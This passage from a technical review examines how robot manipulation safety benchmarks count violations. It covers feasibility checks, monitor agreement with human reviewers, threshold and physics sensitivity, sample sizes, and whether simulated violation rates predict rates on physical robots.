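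Because of the first condition, a very high violation rate doesn't mean that the tasks are impossible to do safely. Four pretrained policies broke the rule in 92% of episodes with a hazard at the start, but each task has a safe solution, and the policies completed 3.8% of these episodes safely.

Fan and colleagues added safety rules to existing tasks, so they checked afterwards for tasks that might be impossible to complete safely. On four of the 58 tasks that at least three policies had completed, more than half of even the safest policy's successes were unsafe. On one of the four, which involves moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy was unsafe. This doesn't prove that a safe success is impossible, because the policies may all have learned the same unsafe behavior. A safe demonstration would prove that it is possible, and Peng and colleagues provide 40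 for each of their 200 tasks.

The second condition rules out monitors that can never be triggered. Fan and colleagues tested policies over 22,500 episodes, and none exceeded the joint torque limit. The policies may have moved the robots gently, or the simulator may be unable to produce torque above the limit. Running a deliberately violent motion could show which explanation is correct.

The multi-agent Lift task needs both checks, because the gripper must stay more than 2 cm above the table while picking up a block that rests on it. Whether this is possible depends on the height of the block and on which point of the gripper the simulator tracks. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube_cfgs*, from a different simulator, specifies a 4 cm cube for a similar task with the same type of arm. Suppose Lift's block is the same size, the gripper points straight down,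 and the tracked point is $p$ cm above the fingertips. The fingers overlap the cube when the tracked point's height above the table, $z$, is below $4+p$ cm, and they hit the table when $z$ falls to $p$ cm.

| Tracked point above the fingertips | Cost-free heights at which the fingers overlap the cube | Can the gripper break the rule above the table? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2 to 4 cm | yes |
| 1 cm | 2 to 5 cm | yes |
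| 3 cm | 3 to 7 cm | no, the fingertips hit the table first |

A safe grasp therefore seems possible for a 4 cm cube, but if the tracked point is at the fingertips, the robot can use only the cube's upper half. With the same tracked point and a 2 cm cube, every grasp would count as a violation. If the tracked point is 3 cm up, the fingers could slam into the table without triggering the monitor.

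Two scripted motions would show which case applies. In the first, the gripper grasps the block near its top and lifts it, and the cost should stay at 0. In the second, the gripper presses its fingertips onto the table, and the cost should be 1. The 2021 paper by Gu and colleagues reports manipulation results only for the peg task, so it includes no trained policy to show that Lift can be done safely.

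### When to start and stop counting

A scene can break a rule before the robot does anything, for example if the simulator places a glass so close to a table edge that it falls. Peng and colleagues check each scene against the rules that must hold at the start. If the scene fails, the simulator places the objects again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

They count violations only after the arm first touches a task object, which also avoids blaming a policy for a bad starting scene. None of their episodes needed this exemption, but it is flawed because it considers only the first violation of any rule. If that violation came before first contact, the whole episode counts as safe. A glass could fall over at step 3 and the robot could then knock everything else off the table, and the episode would still count as safe. With two arms, a collision between them before first contact would excuse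 every later violation. When the scene itself causes a violation, it would be better to discard the episode and run it again, or to reset the monitors at first contact.

Objects may also move as the scene settles. According to robosuite's *How to create a custom object*, the original Lift task places its cube 1 cm above the table, so the cube presumably drops for about 0.05 seconds. Fan and colleagues prohibit moving bystander objects by more than 5 mm. Under a similar rule, the drop alone would be a violation if movement were measured from the cube's position at reset. Luo and colleagues estimate starting positions from the first five frames to reduce this kind of noise.

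A simple check for the multi-agent suites is to reset the simulator many times, hold the robot still and record the safety cost. For example, if the hand in Safety-Gymnasium's Safe Finger tasks starts with a straight forefinger, every episode begins with a cost that no policy can avoid.

The violation count also depends on when the episode ends. Peng and colleagues end it once the goal has held for 10 steps, or half a second at 20 commands per second. Luo and colleagues hold the robot still and run the simulation for another five seconds. A stack of blocks that toppled two seconds after completion would count as a violation in the second benchmark but as a safe success in the first.

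### Agreement with people

Luo and colleagues also compared their monitors with human judgments of 240 episodes. Reviewers watched a video of each episode, read the task's safety requirement and labelled the episode safe or unsafe without seeing the monitor's result. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Hazard | Both found a violation | Monitor only | Reviewer only | Both found none |
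|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the start | 73 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| During the motion | 54 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| Left at the end | 33 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| All | 160 | 7 | 2 | 71 |

Precision is the share of the monitor's violations that reviewers confirmed, and recall is the share of the reviewers' violations that the monitor found:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{160}{167}=95.81\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{160}{162}=98.77\%.$$

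These figures are high partly because violations were common. For hazards present at the start, a monitor that flagged every episode would have had a precision of 91% and a recall of 100%. The actual monitor flagged two of the seven episodes in this group that reviewers considered safe.

The monitor's precision could be much lower for a safer policy. Across all three groups, it flagged 7 of the 78 episodes that reviewers considered safe, or 9%. If the same error rates applied to a policy that broke a rule in 10 of 1,000 episodes, the monitor would flag nearly all 10 of those episodes and about 89 safe ones, so its precision would be about 10%.

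However, some of the seven disagreements may be the reviewers' mistakes. The monitor registers a contact if the force exceeds 0.1 N, about the weight of a 10-gram object, for several frames. Such a light touch may not move anything, and the robot's arm may block the camera's view. If a video shows a scene 1 m wide in 640 pixels, a 1 mm gap is smaller than a pixel, so a near miss looks the same as a touch. A 20-millisecond contact can also fall between two frames of a video at 30 frames per second. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the human labels as a consistency check rather than as the truth.

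The reviewers knew the rule for each task, so the comparison mainly tests whether the monitors apply the rules correctly. It is weaker evidence that the rules cover everything dangerous in the scene.

A scripted motion would test the counter on the multi-agent finger limits better than human review, because people can't see the difference between 9.9 and 10.1 degrees. If the forefinger joint moves from 0 to 20 degrees in one-degree steps, a correct counter for the 10-degree limit should record exactly 10 violation steps.

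### Changing the threshold

Fan and colleagues rescored the same recorded episodes with different limits to check whether the order of the policies changed. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair of policies keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs swap as keep it. Changing the force limit affected the order most. The last two columns compare the rankings by share of safe episodes, across four LIBERO suites and one RoboCasa suite.

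| Force limit | Safe episodes, LIBERO | Safe episodes, RoboCasa | Average $\tau$ against the 200 N ranking | Suites with the same safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |

A $\tau$ of 0.55 means about 78% of pairs keep their order if there are no ties. Absolute rates are much less stable, since the share of safe RoboCasa episodes nearly triples between the strictest and loosest limits.

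Fan and colleagues conclude that rankings are robust to moderate changes in the thresholds, with an average $\tau$ of 0.84 over six such changes and three safety measures. For two extreme changes, which loosened limits by up to a factor of ten, the average was only 0.53. The 0.84 is an average of 90 comparisons, and in 33 of them the new limit changed no policy's score, so the rankings could not differ. Without those 33, the average is 0.75. The conclusion is reasonable for the overall order but too strong for the force limit, since raising it to 500 N changed which policy ranked safest in every suite.

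Some of those changes may mean little, because Fan and colleagues count a new tie for first place as a change, and the leading policies were often almost equal. In one LIBERO suite, the top two were safe in 91.5% and 91.0% of 200 episodes, a difference of one episode.

Counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa. The average $\tau$ for the share of safe episodes was 0.72, so the minimum duration affected the ranking about as much as raising the force limit to 500 N did.

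### Changing the contact model or the time step

Researchers can rescore existing episodes when they change a threshold because the motion stays the same. Changing how the simulator handles contact can alter both the measured force and what the robot does next, so researchers have to run the episodes again.

A simple model shows how much the measured force can change. Suppose that a gripper with an effective mass $m$ of 2 kg hits a surface at a speed $v$ of 0.5 m/s, and that the simulator treats the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$ without damping. The peak force and the duration of the contact are

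$$F_{\max}=v\sqrt{km}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T=\pi\sqrt{m/k}.$$

| Stiffness | Peak force | Duration | Force multiplied by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 N/m | 224 N | 14 ms | 2 N·s |
| 50,000 N/m | 158 N | 20 ms | 2 N·s |

The same impact exceeds a 200 N limit with the stiffer contact but not with the softer one. The force summed over time steps and multiplied by the step length is the same in both cases. A limit on peak force is therefore more sensitive to contact stiffness than a limit on accumulated force.

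The time between readings also affects what a monitor records. Luo and colleagues run their physics engine at 120 steps per second, or one every 8.3 ms. If a monitor sampled the stiffer blow at that rate, its highest reading could be anywhere from 133 to 224 N, depending on when the blow began. With one instantaneous reading per command, at 20 commands per second, it would miss the blow completely about 72% of the time.

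Such changes could reverse a ranking if policies make different kinds of contact. Suppose one policy causes two impacts of 400 N in 100 episodes and another causes ten of 220 N, each in a separate episode. The first ranks as safer under a 200 N limit. If a softer contact model lowered every peak force by 30%, the first policy would still have two violations and the second would have none.

A researcher could test a real benchmark by rerunning each policy from the same starting scenes with half the physics time step and with several contact stiffnesses, keeping the command rate fixed. The test also needs repeat runs with unchanged settings to measure random variation. Peng and colleagues report some random variation from rendering even though they start every policy from identical saved scenes, and differences of that size shouldn't count as sensitivity to the physics settings.

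### How many episodes a claim of safety needs

Gu and colleagues list 32 evaluation episodes in their experimental settings. Suppose that a policy completes 32 independent episodes without a violation. If its true chance of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{32}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{32}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/32}\approx 0.089.$$

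Thirty-two episodes without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate as high as about 9%. One violation would raise that limit to about 14%. Much lower limits require many more episodes without violations.

| Independent episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The upper bound should be calculated from episodes rather than steps, because a peg that is clear of the limit at one step is almost always clear at the next. At 2,000 steps each, 32 peg episodes contain 64,000 steps, and wrongly treating these as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.005% per step. A policy that jammed the peg in 5% of episodes would still have a 19% chance of getting through all 32 without a jam.

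A standard approximation shows how much information the steps add. For $n$ episodes of $m$ steps, where $\rho$ is the correlation between steps in the same episode, the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Even with a modest correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the 64,000 steps are equivalent to only about 319 independent steps. If each episode is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective number is 32.

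Pooling episodes from separately trained policies causes a similar problem. Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds. If each resulting policy had 32 episodes without a violation, treating all 160 as independent would give an upper limit of 1.9% on the violation rate. But if 80% of training runs produce a policy that never breaks the rule and 20% produce one that breaks it in half its episodes, the average violation rate is 10%. There is still a 33% chance that all five runs produce policies that never break the rule, so that none of the 160 episodes contains a violation.

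A claim about one particular policy should use only that policy's episodes as evidence, while a claim about the training algorithm should treat each training run as one observation. Five good runs are compatible with up to 45% of the algorithm's runs being bad.

The word "seed" also has different meanings across papers. Gu and colleagues' seeds are separate training runs. Peng and colleagues use three seeds for the randomness in a policy's actions, and run the same policies through 1,000 fixed scenarios with each seed. For Luo and colleagues, a seed is a fixed arrangement of objects. They use three arrangements per task and run each policy 10 times on each, so the 30 episodes cover only three scenes. If a policy and simulator were fully deterministic, the 10 repeats would be identical and count as one trial.

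### Tests reported for the multi-agent suites

For Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, Gu and colleagues' 2021 paper reports no test of feasibility, clean starts, agreement with people or sensitivity to thresholds. It does report results over five training seeds, which is useful evidence about the algorithms. The near-zero costs on the peg task show that policies can follow the rule, but they are only partial evidence that a safe success is possible, because the paper plots reward rather than the share of episodes in which the peg went in.

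Safety-Gymnasium bases its speed limits for walking and running robots on experiments, a form of calibration that helps make the limits neither trivial nor impossible to meet. The thresholds for the hands and FreightFranka would need a similar experiment.

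## Whether simulated violation counts predict those of physical robots

No one seems to have compared the safety costs of the three multi-agent suites with violations on a physical robot. Gu and colleagues left physical tests to later work, and Ji and colleagues report only simulated results. The closest evidence is a single-arm test in which simulation predicted success rates well but barely predicted violation rates.

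A simulated result can carry over to hardware in three ways. The policy may still complete its task, several policies may keep their ranking, or the violation rate may stay about the same. One of these can hold without the others, and someone deciding whether to let a robot handle glassware needs the violation rate. If two policies break a rule in 2% and 4% of simulated episodes but in 20% and 40% of physical ones, the ranking carries over but the simulated rates are too low by a factor of ten.

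### A single arm in both domains

Peng and colleagues ran fine-tuned versions of $\pi_{0.5}$, $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1.6 on a simulated and a physical Franka arm. They used one Clutter scene and one Cabinet scene, and shortened the Cabinet task so that it ended once the drawer was open and its path was clear. The physical scenes roughly matched the simulated ones. Each policy ran 30 episodes in the original scene and 30 in a changed one, both in simulation and on the physical arm. The target object looked different in half of the changed episodes, and the objects were in new places in the other half.

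This gives twelve matched cells, each with 30 simulated and 30 physical episodes. The automatic monitor judged violations in simulation, but it reads the simulator's state, so the operator judged them on hardware. The table counts all successes, including unsafe ones.

| Scene | Policy | Successes, simulated | Successes, physical | Violations, simulated | Violations, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
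| Clutter, original | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 18 | 27 | 0 | 17 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 15 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, original | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 8 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
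| | GR00T | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The robots succeeded in 131 of 360 simulated episodes and 134 of 360 physical ones, but violations rose from 46 in simulation to 123 on the physical robots. Nearly all of that increase came from the changed scenes, where the simulator recorded 19 violations and the operator recorded 90. In the original scenes, the simulator recorded 27 and the operator 33.

Peng and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation. For simulated rates $x_i$ and physical rates $y_i$ with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

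$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

An $r$ of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Across the twelve cells, $r$ was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for the violation rate. Even a high $r$ would not show that the simulated and physical rates are equal, because $r$ is also 1 if every physical rate is ten times the simulated one.

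Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first claim holds only if "safer" means having more safe successes. On that measure, $\pi_{0.5}$ came first, $\pi_0$ second and GR00T third in all four settings, both in simulation and on hardware. Since the order never varied, the four matches are little more than one piece of evidence, and a random order of three policies would match one time in six. By violation rate, however, the simulator did not separate the policies at all in Clutter, and only two of the six pairwise orderings it gave in Cabinet held on hardware. In the changed Cabinet scene, the hardware order was the exact reverse of the simulated one.

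The correlation for safe success also depends little on safety. Only 4 of the 131 simulated successes were unsafe, so success and safe success were nearly the same in simulation. On hardware, 32 of 134 successes were unsafe. In the published counts, simulated success correlates with physical safe success at 0.89, slightly more strongly than simulated safe success does, so the simulator's safety results did not help predict which policies would succeed safely in this test.

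### Possible reasons for the mismatch

Thirty episodes per cell is a small number, and random variation lowers correlations. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of the variation between cells that are not sampling noise, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

For the violation rates, these shares are about 0.86 in simulation and 0.93 on hardware, so even if the true rates were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be about 0.89. Noise within the cells therefore can't explain the measured correlation of 0.09.

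The small number of cells is a more serious limitation. If the cells were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.6. They are not fully independent, because they come from only two scenes and three policies. The test is good evidence against a correlation as strong as the one for success, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

A correlation can also be low because one of the quantities hardly varies. All six Clutter cells had a simulated violation rate of zero, so the simulator could not have predicted any differences among them. But the correlation was still 0.02 across the six Cabinet cells, where the simulated violation rate ranged from 13% to 40%. For success in the same cells, the correlation was 0.92.

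Changing the scene seems to matter more. The correlation between simulated and physical violation rates was 0.79 in the original scenes and −0.80 in the changed ones, though each figure is based on six cells. The physical changes may have been larger than the simulated ones, but they don't seem to have made the tasks harder overall, since the policies succeeded slightly more often in the changed physical scenes than in the changed simulated ones (59 times against 51). A new layout could still have put a bystander object in the arm's way without making the target harder to reach. In physical Clutter, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 26 times in the original scene, always safely, and 27 times in the changed scene, 14 of them unsafely.

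Differences in contact physics could produce the same pattern. Suppose that an arm slowly pushes a cup with a base of width $b$ at height $h$, and that the friction coefficient between cup and table is $\mu$. The cup tips over instead of sliding if

$$\mu>\frac{b}{2h}.$$

A cup with an 8 cm base, pushed at a height of 10 cm, tips instead of sliding if its coefficient of friction with the table exceeds 0.4. It slides harmlessly in a simulator that sets the coefficient at 0.35 but falls over on a real table where it is 0.45. The arm may retrieve its target either way, so the error in friction would change the violation rate much more than the success rate.

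The operator's judgement is another possible cause. The simulated monitor treats a Clutter object as toppled when it tilts by more than 45 degrees, which is hard to judge by eye. An operator might also count an object that rocks and then settles. The published results are not enough to distinguish the effect of the operator's judgement from a difference in physics.

The Clutter results give a reason to check the simulator first. In the full benchmark, seven policies ran 5,775 simulated Clutter episodes in original and changed scenes without a violation, yet 57 of the 180 physical episodes had one. A researcher could deliberately sweep the simulated arm through the tableware. The monitor would be at fault if objects fell and it recorded nothing, and the simulated physics would be at fault if the objects did not fall. To test the operator's verdicts, the researcher could track the physical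 objects with cameras and apply the 45-degree threshold to their measured tilt.

### From a low simulated count to safe hardware

Someone who argues that a policy will be safe on hardware because it rarely broke a rule in simulation relies on five premises:

1. The physical check detects the same event as the simulated monitor.
2. Both apply the same threshold.
3. Simulated contact behaves like real contact.
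4. The policy gets into the same situations about as often.
5. There are enough trials to support a claim of a low rate.

A simulator has access to every position and contact, but a laboratory has to rely on cameras, joint sensors and perhaps force sensors, so some simulated events have no clear physical counterpart. For example, Deng and colleagues' rule against poking covers "unintended" contact, and no sensor can measure intention. The best solution is to use rules based on quantities that hardware can measure. The finger limits in the multi-agent suites meet this standard, because a physical hand measures its own joint angles and a laboratory could apply the simulated formula to them. These limits are poor proxies for damage, but their violation counts would be among the easiest to compare between simulation and hardware.

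A policy that stays just inside a limit in simulation can exceed the same limit on hardware because of a small sensor error. A designer can allow for this with a stricter limit in simulation. If a policy keeps the forefinger within 8 degrees in simulation, it has 2 degrees to spare under a 10-degree limit on hardware. But the margin may make the task harder. In the Lift task, if the simulator tracks the fingertips and the block is a 4 cm cube, raising the required clearance from 2 cm to 3 cm would halve the range of heights at which the gripper can hold the block without a violation.

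Whether a simulated robot tips a cup depends on friction, mass and other settings that may not match the real values. Researchers often vary these settings at random during training and testing. If violations stay rare across a wide range, the result no longer depends on one guess about friction. The real value may still lie outside the range, and Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that this kind of randomization gives no safety guarantee at deployment. The problem matters much less for rules that keep a robot's base out of an area, since the base can break them without touching anything.

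Simulated and physical trials can also differ in exposure, meaning how often the robot gets into a situation where a violation could occur. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of knocking over a glass whenever it reaches past one. If it reaches past a glass in 10% of simulated episodes and 60% of physical ones, its violation rate is 2% in simulation and 12% on hardware, even if the simulator models contact perfectly. GR00T's results in the physical Cabinet scene may be an example. Its violations fell from 21 to 4 when the scene changed, while its safe failures rose from 8 to 25. It may have stopped reaching the objects, but the outcome counts do not include whether the arm touched anything. Comparing violation rates only among exposed episodes in both domains would control for this difference.

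With several arms, the risk of a violation also depends on timing. In simulation, two arms may safely take turns passing through the same space. If one arm moves at 0.5 m/s and its commands arrive 50 milliseconds late on hardware, it will be 2.5 cm behind its simulated position, enough to turn a 2 cm gap into a collision. The arms can therefore violate a constraint on the pair even if each follows its own path accurately.

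More simulated trials would not fix any of these mismatches. If the 5,775 Clutter episodes without violations were independent, they would put the simulated violation rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but the rate in the physical test was 32%. Physical trials measure the right quantity but are scarce, and 30 episodes without violations are compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%. Researchers can use simulation to screen out bad policies and save the physical trials for the few that remain, but only if bad policies also commit violations in simulation, which the policies in Clutter did not.

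The argument that simulated violation counts predict physical ones is therefore reasonable for a joint limit that the robot's sensors can check, provided the simulated policy stays well inside it. The argument is weak for toppled objects, because small errors in friction or in the arm's path can determine whether an object falls.

### Physical tests with two or more arms

Deng and colleagues tested their steering method on a Galaxea R1, a humanoid robot with two seven-joint arms. The robot passed a banana from one arm to the other, poured water, wiped a bowl, and placed a cup and a banana on a plate. They report that unsafe interactions fell by 30.0% on the robot, compared with 18.8% in simulation. The simulated figure is a difference in percentage points, so the physical one presumably is too.

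The method seems to reduce danger both in simulation and on physical robots, but this does not show that a simulated danger rate predicts a physical one. The two sets of tasks are different, although both include pouring water and a handover. A fall of 30 points also leaves the actual rates unknown, since it could be from 60% to 30% or from 35% to 5%. The criteria for danger probably differed too. The simulated tests used collision monitoring and distance thresholds, whereas the success criterion for wiping the physical bowl rules out "excessive force" without giving a number.

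*DuoBench* is better designed for comparing simulated and physical results. It reproduces four of its eleven simulated tasks on a physical pair of Franka arms, using 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. In Hinge-Chest, one arm holds a lid open while the other inserts a cube. In Ball-Maze, both arms tilt a board to roll a ball to a goal. Transfer-Cube is a handover, and Bin-Sort requires putting two cubes into matching bowls. Each policy ran 300 simulated episodes and 15 physical ones per task. The table gives the simulated success rate followed by the physical one.

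| Task | ACT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge-Chest | 26.7% / 0% | 26.7% / 0% | 12.0% / 0% |
| Ball-Maze | 8.0% / 7% | 5.0% / 0% | 2.0% / 20% |
| Transfer-Cube | 10.0% / 0% | 13.0% / 40% | 9.3% / 0% |
| Bin-Sort | 0.7% / 7% | 1.7% / 20% | 1.0% / 0% |

Across these twelve pairs, the correlation between simulated and physical success is about −0.20, against 0.91 in the single-arm test, so even success in simulation does not always predict success on physical robots. But this comparison is less direct, because the policies were trained on simulated demonstrations for the simulated tests and on physical ones for the physical tests. The table therefore shows whether a task is similarly hard to learn in both domains, rather than what happens when one trained policy moves from a simulator to a robot. With 15 physical episodes, a single success also changes the rate by about 7 points.

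The stages at which the policies failed matched better. *DuoBench* divides each task into stages and measures what share of the episodes that reach one stage also reach the next. The stage with the lowest share was the same in simulation and on the physical robots for 9 of the 12 pairs. In Ball-Maze, for example, all three policies had the most trouble guiding the ball to the goal. If violations follow the same pattern, simulation might show which part of a handover is dangerous even when the overall violation rate is wrong. The benchmark cannot test this because it does not record a safety cost. Counting collisions between the arms in the paired tasks would be one of the more direct ways to test it.

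*CoEnv* (2026) takes a different approach, which is to check each movement before the physical arms make it. A coding agent writes a program for two or three arms and debugs it in a simulated copy of the actual workspace. Before each short movement on hardware, the system calculates the volume $\mathcal V^{(i)}$ that every arm $i$ will sweep through. It allows the movement only if

$$\mathcal V^{(i)}\cap\mathcal V^{(j)}=\emptyset \quad\text{for all } i\ne j,$$

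and otherwise discards it and plans again.

If the volumes that the two arms sweep through during a movement do not overlap, the arms can't collide even if one lags, as long as both stay on their planned paths. This check is somewhat overcautious because it also rejects movements in which the arms would use the same space at different times. The system would also need to enlarge the volumes to allow for errors in the measured positions of the arms' bases.

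No two arms collided in 100 physical runs across five tasks. Half of the runs used a version of the system without the coding agent. This is encouraging, but *CoEnv* does not compare simulated and physical violation rates, and it includes no physical runs without the check. The lack of collisions could be due to the check, to careful programs or to tasks in which collisions were unlikely. The check also does not cover contact with objects. Errors in the estimated positions of objects were one of the main causes of failed grasps and placements, so predictions about objects were apparently less reliable than predictions about the arms.

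### A guarantee based on physical data

In their method, Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess start with a physical robot that already runs a safe policy $\pi$ and train a candidate replacement $\tilde\pi$ in a simulator. They decide whether to deploy $\tilde\pi$ using only episodes that the robot recorded under $\pi$, so the decision does not rely on the simulated cost.

The method reweights those episodes. If the candidate would choose a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old policy chose it with probability 0.3, that step has a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights up to each step $t$ gives the candidate's expected discounted cost on the physical robot:

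$$J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}\right)c_t\right].$$

As recorded episodes accumulate, the method calculates an upper confidence limit on this cost and deploys the candidate once the limit is within the budget. The limit remains valid however often the researcher checks it. Later candidates go through the same test, with a fixed total probability of error divided among all the tests.

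In the published experiments, that total was 0.075, with another 0.025 for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. The theorem therefore gives at least a 90% chance that every deployed policy has an expected cost within the budget. An inaccurate simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it may produce worse candidates, which need more physical data to pass or never pass. The theorem assumes that the recorded episodes are independent, that the robot and its surroundings do not change, that the weights have a known upper limit, and that no one used the test data to train or choose the candidate. Like the budgets in the multi-agent suites, the guarantee applies to average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget.

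Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu only in simulation, using a second simulator with different settings in place of the real world. They used a running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task and a small grid world. With 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept to its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. These results support the statistics, but they do not test whether a laboratory can measure the cost correctly or whether the assumptions hold for a real arm.

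The paper also includes a formula for how far the real and simulated costs of a policy can differ. If the starting conditions match and each step costs at most 1, the difference is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ is the average difference between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_T=0.001$, the costs can differ by 9.9, a third of the peg task's budget of 30. For rigid arms the formula is usually useless. If both domains are deterministic and their predicted positions always differ by a fraction of a millimetre, $\varepsilon_T$ is 1 and the limit is 9,900, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100.

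Applying Dejavu to several agents would probably require a lot of physical data, because the weight for a team is the product of the agents' weights. If the candidate makes one arm's recorded action 5% more likely at every step, the weight after 100 steps is about 130. If it does this for both arms, the weight is about 17,000. Keeping the candidate close to the old policy limits this growth, but it also limits how much the candidate can improve.

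Even moderate weights can require many hours of robot time. Suppose the weights in the peg task never exceed 10 and a candidate has a true discounted cost of 20 against the budget of 30. The paper's lower bound on the expected number of episodes before the candidate passes is about 770 at the error level of the first test. At 100 seconds per episode, the arms would have to run for about 21 hours before that one policy passed. They would also need a safe policy to run during that time and a physical monitor to detect when the peg goes too deep.
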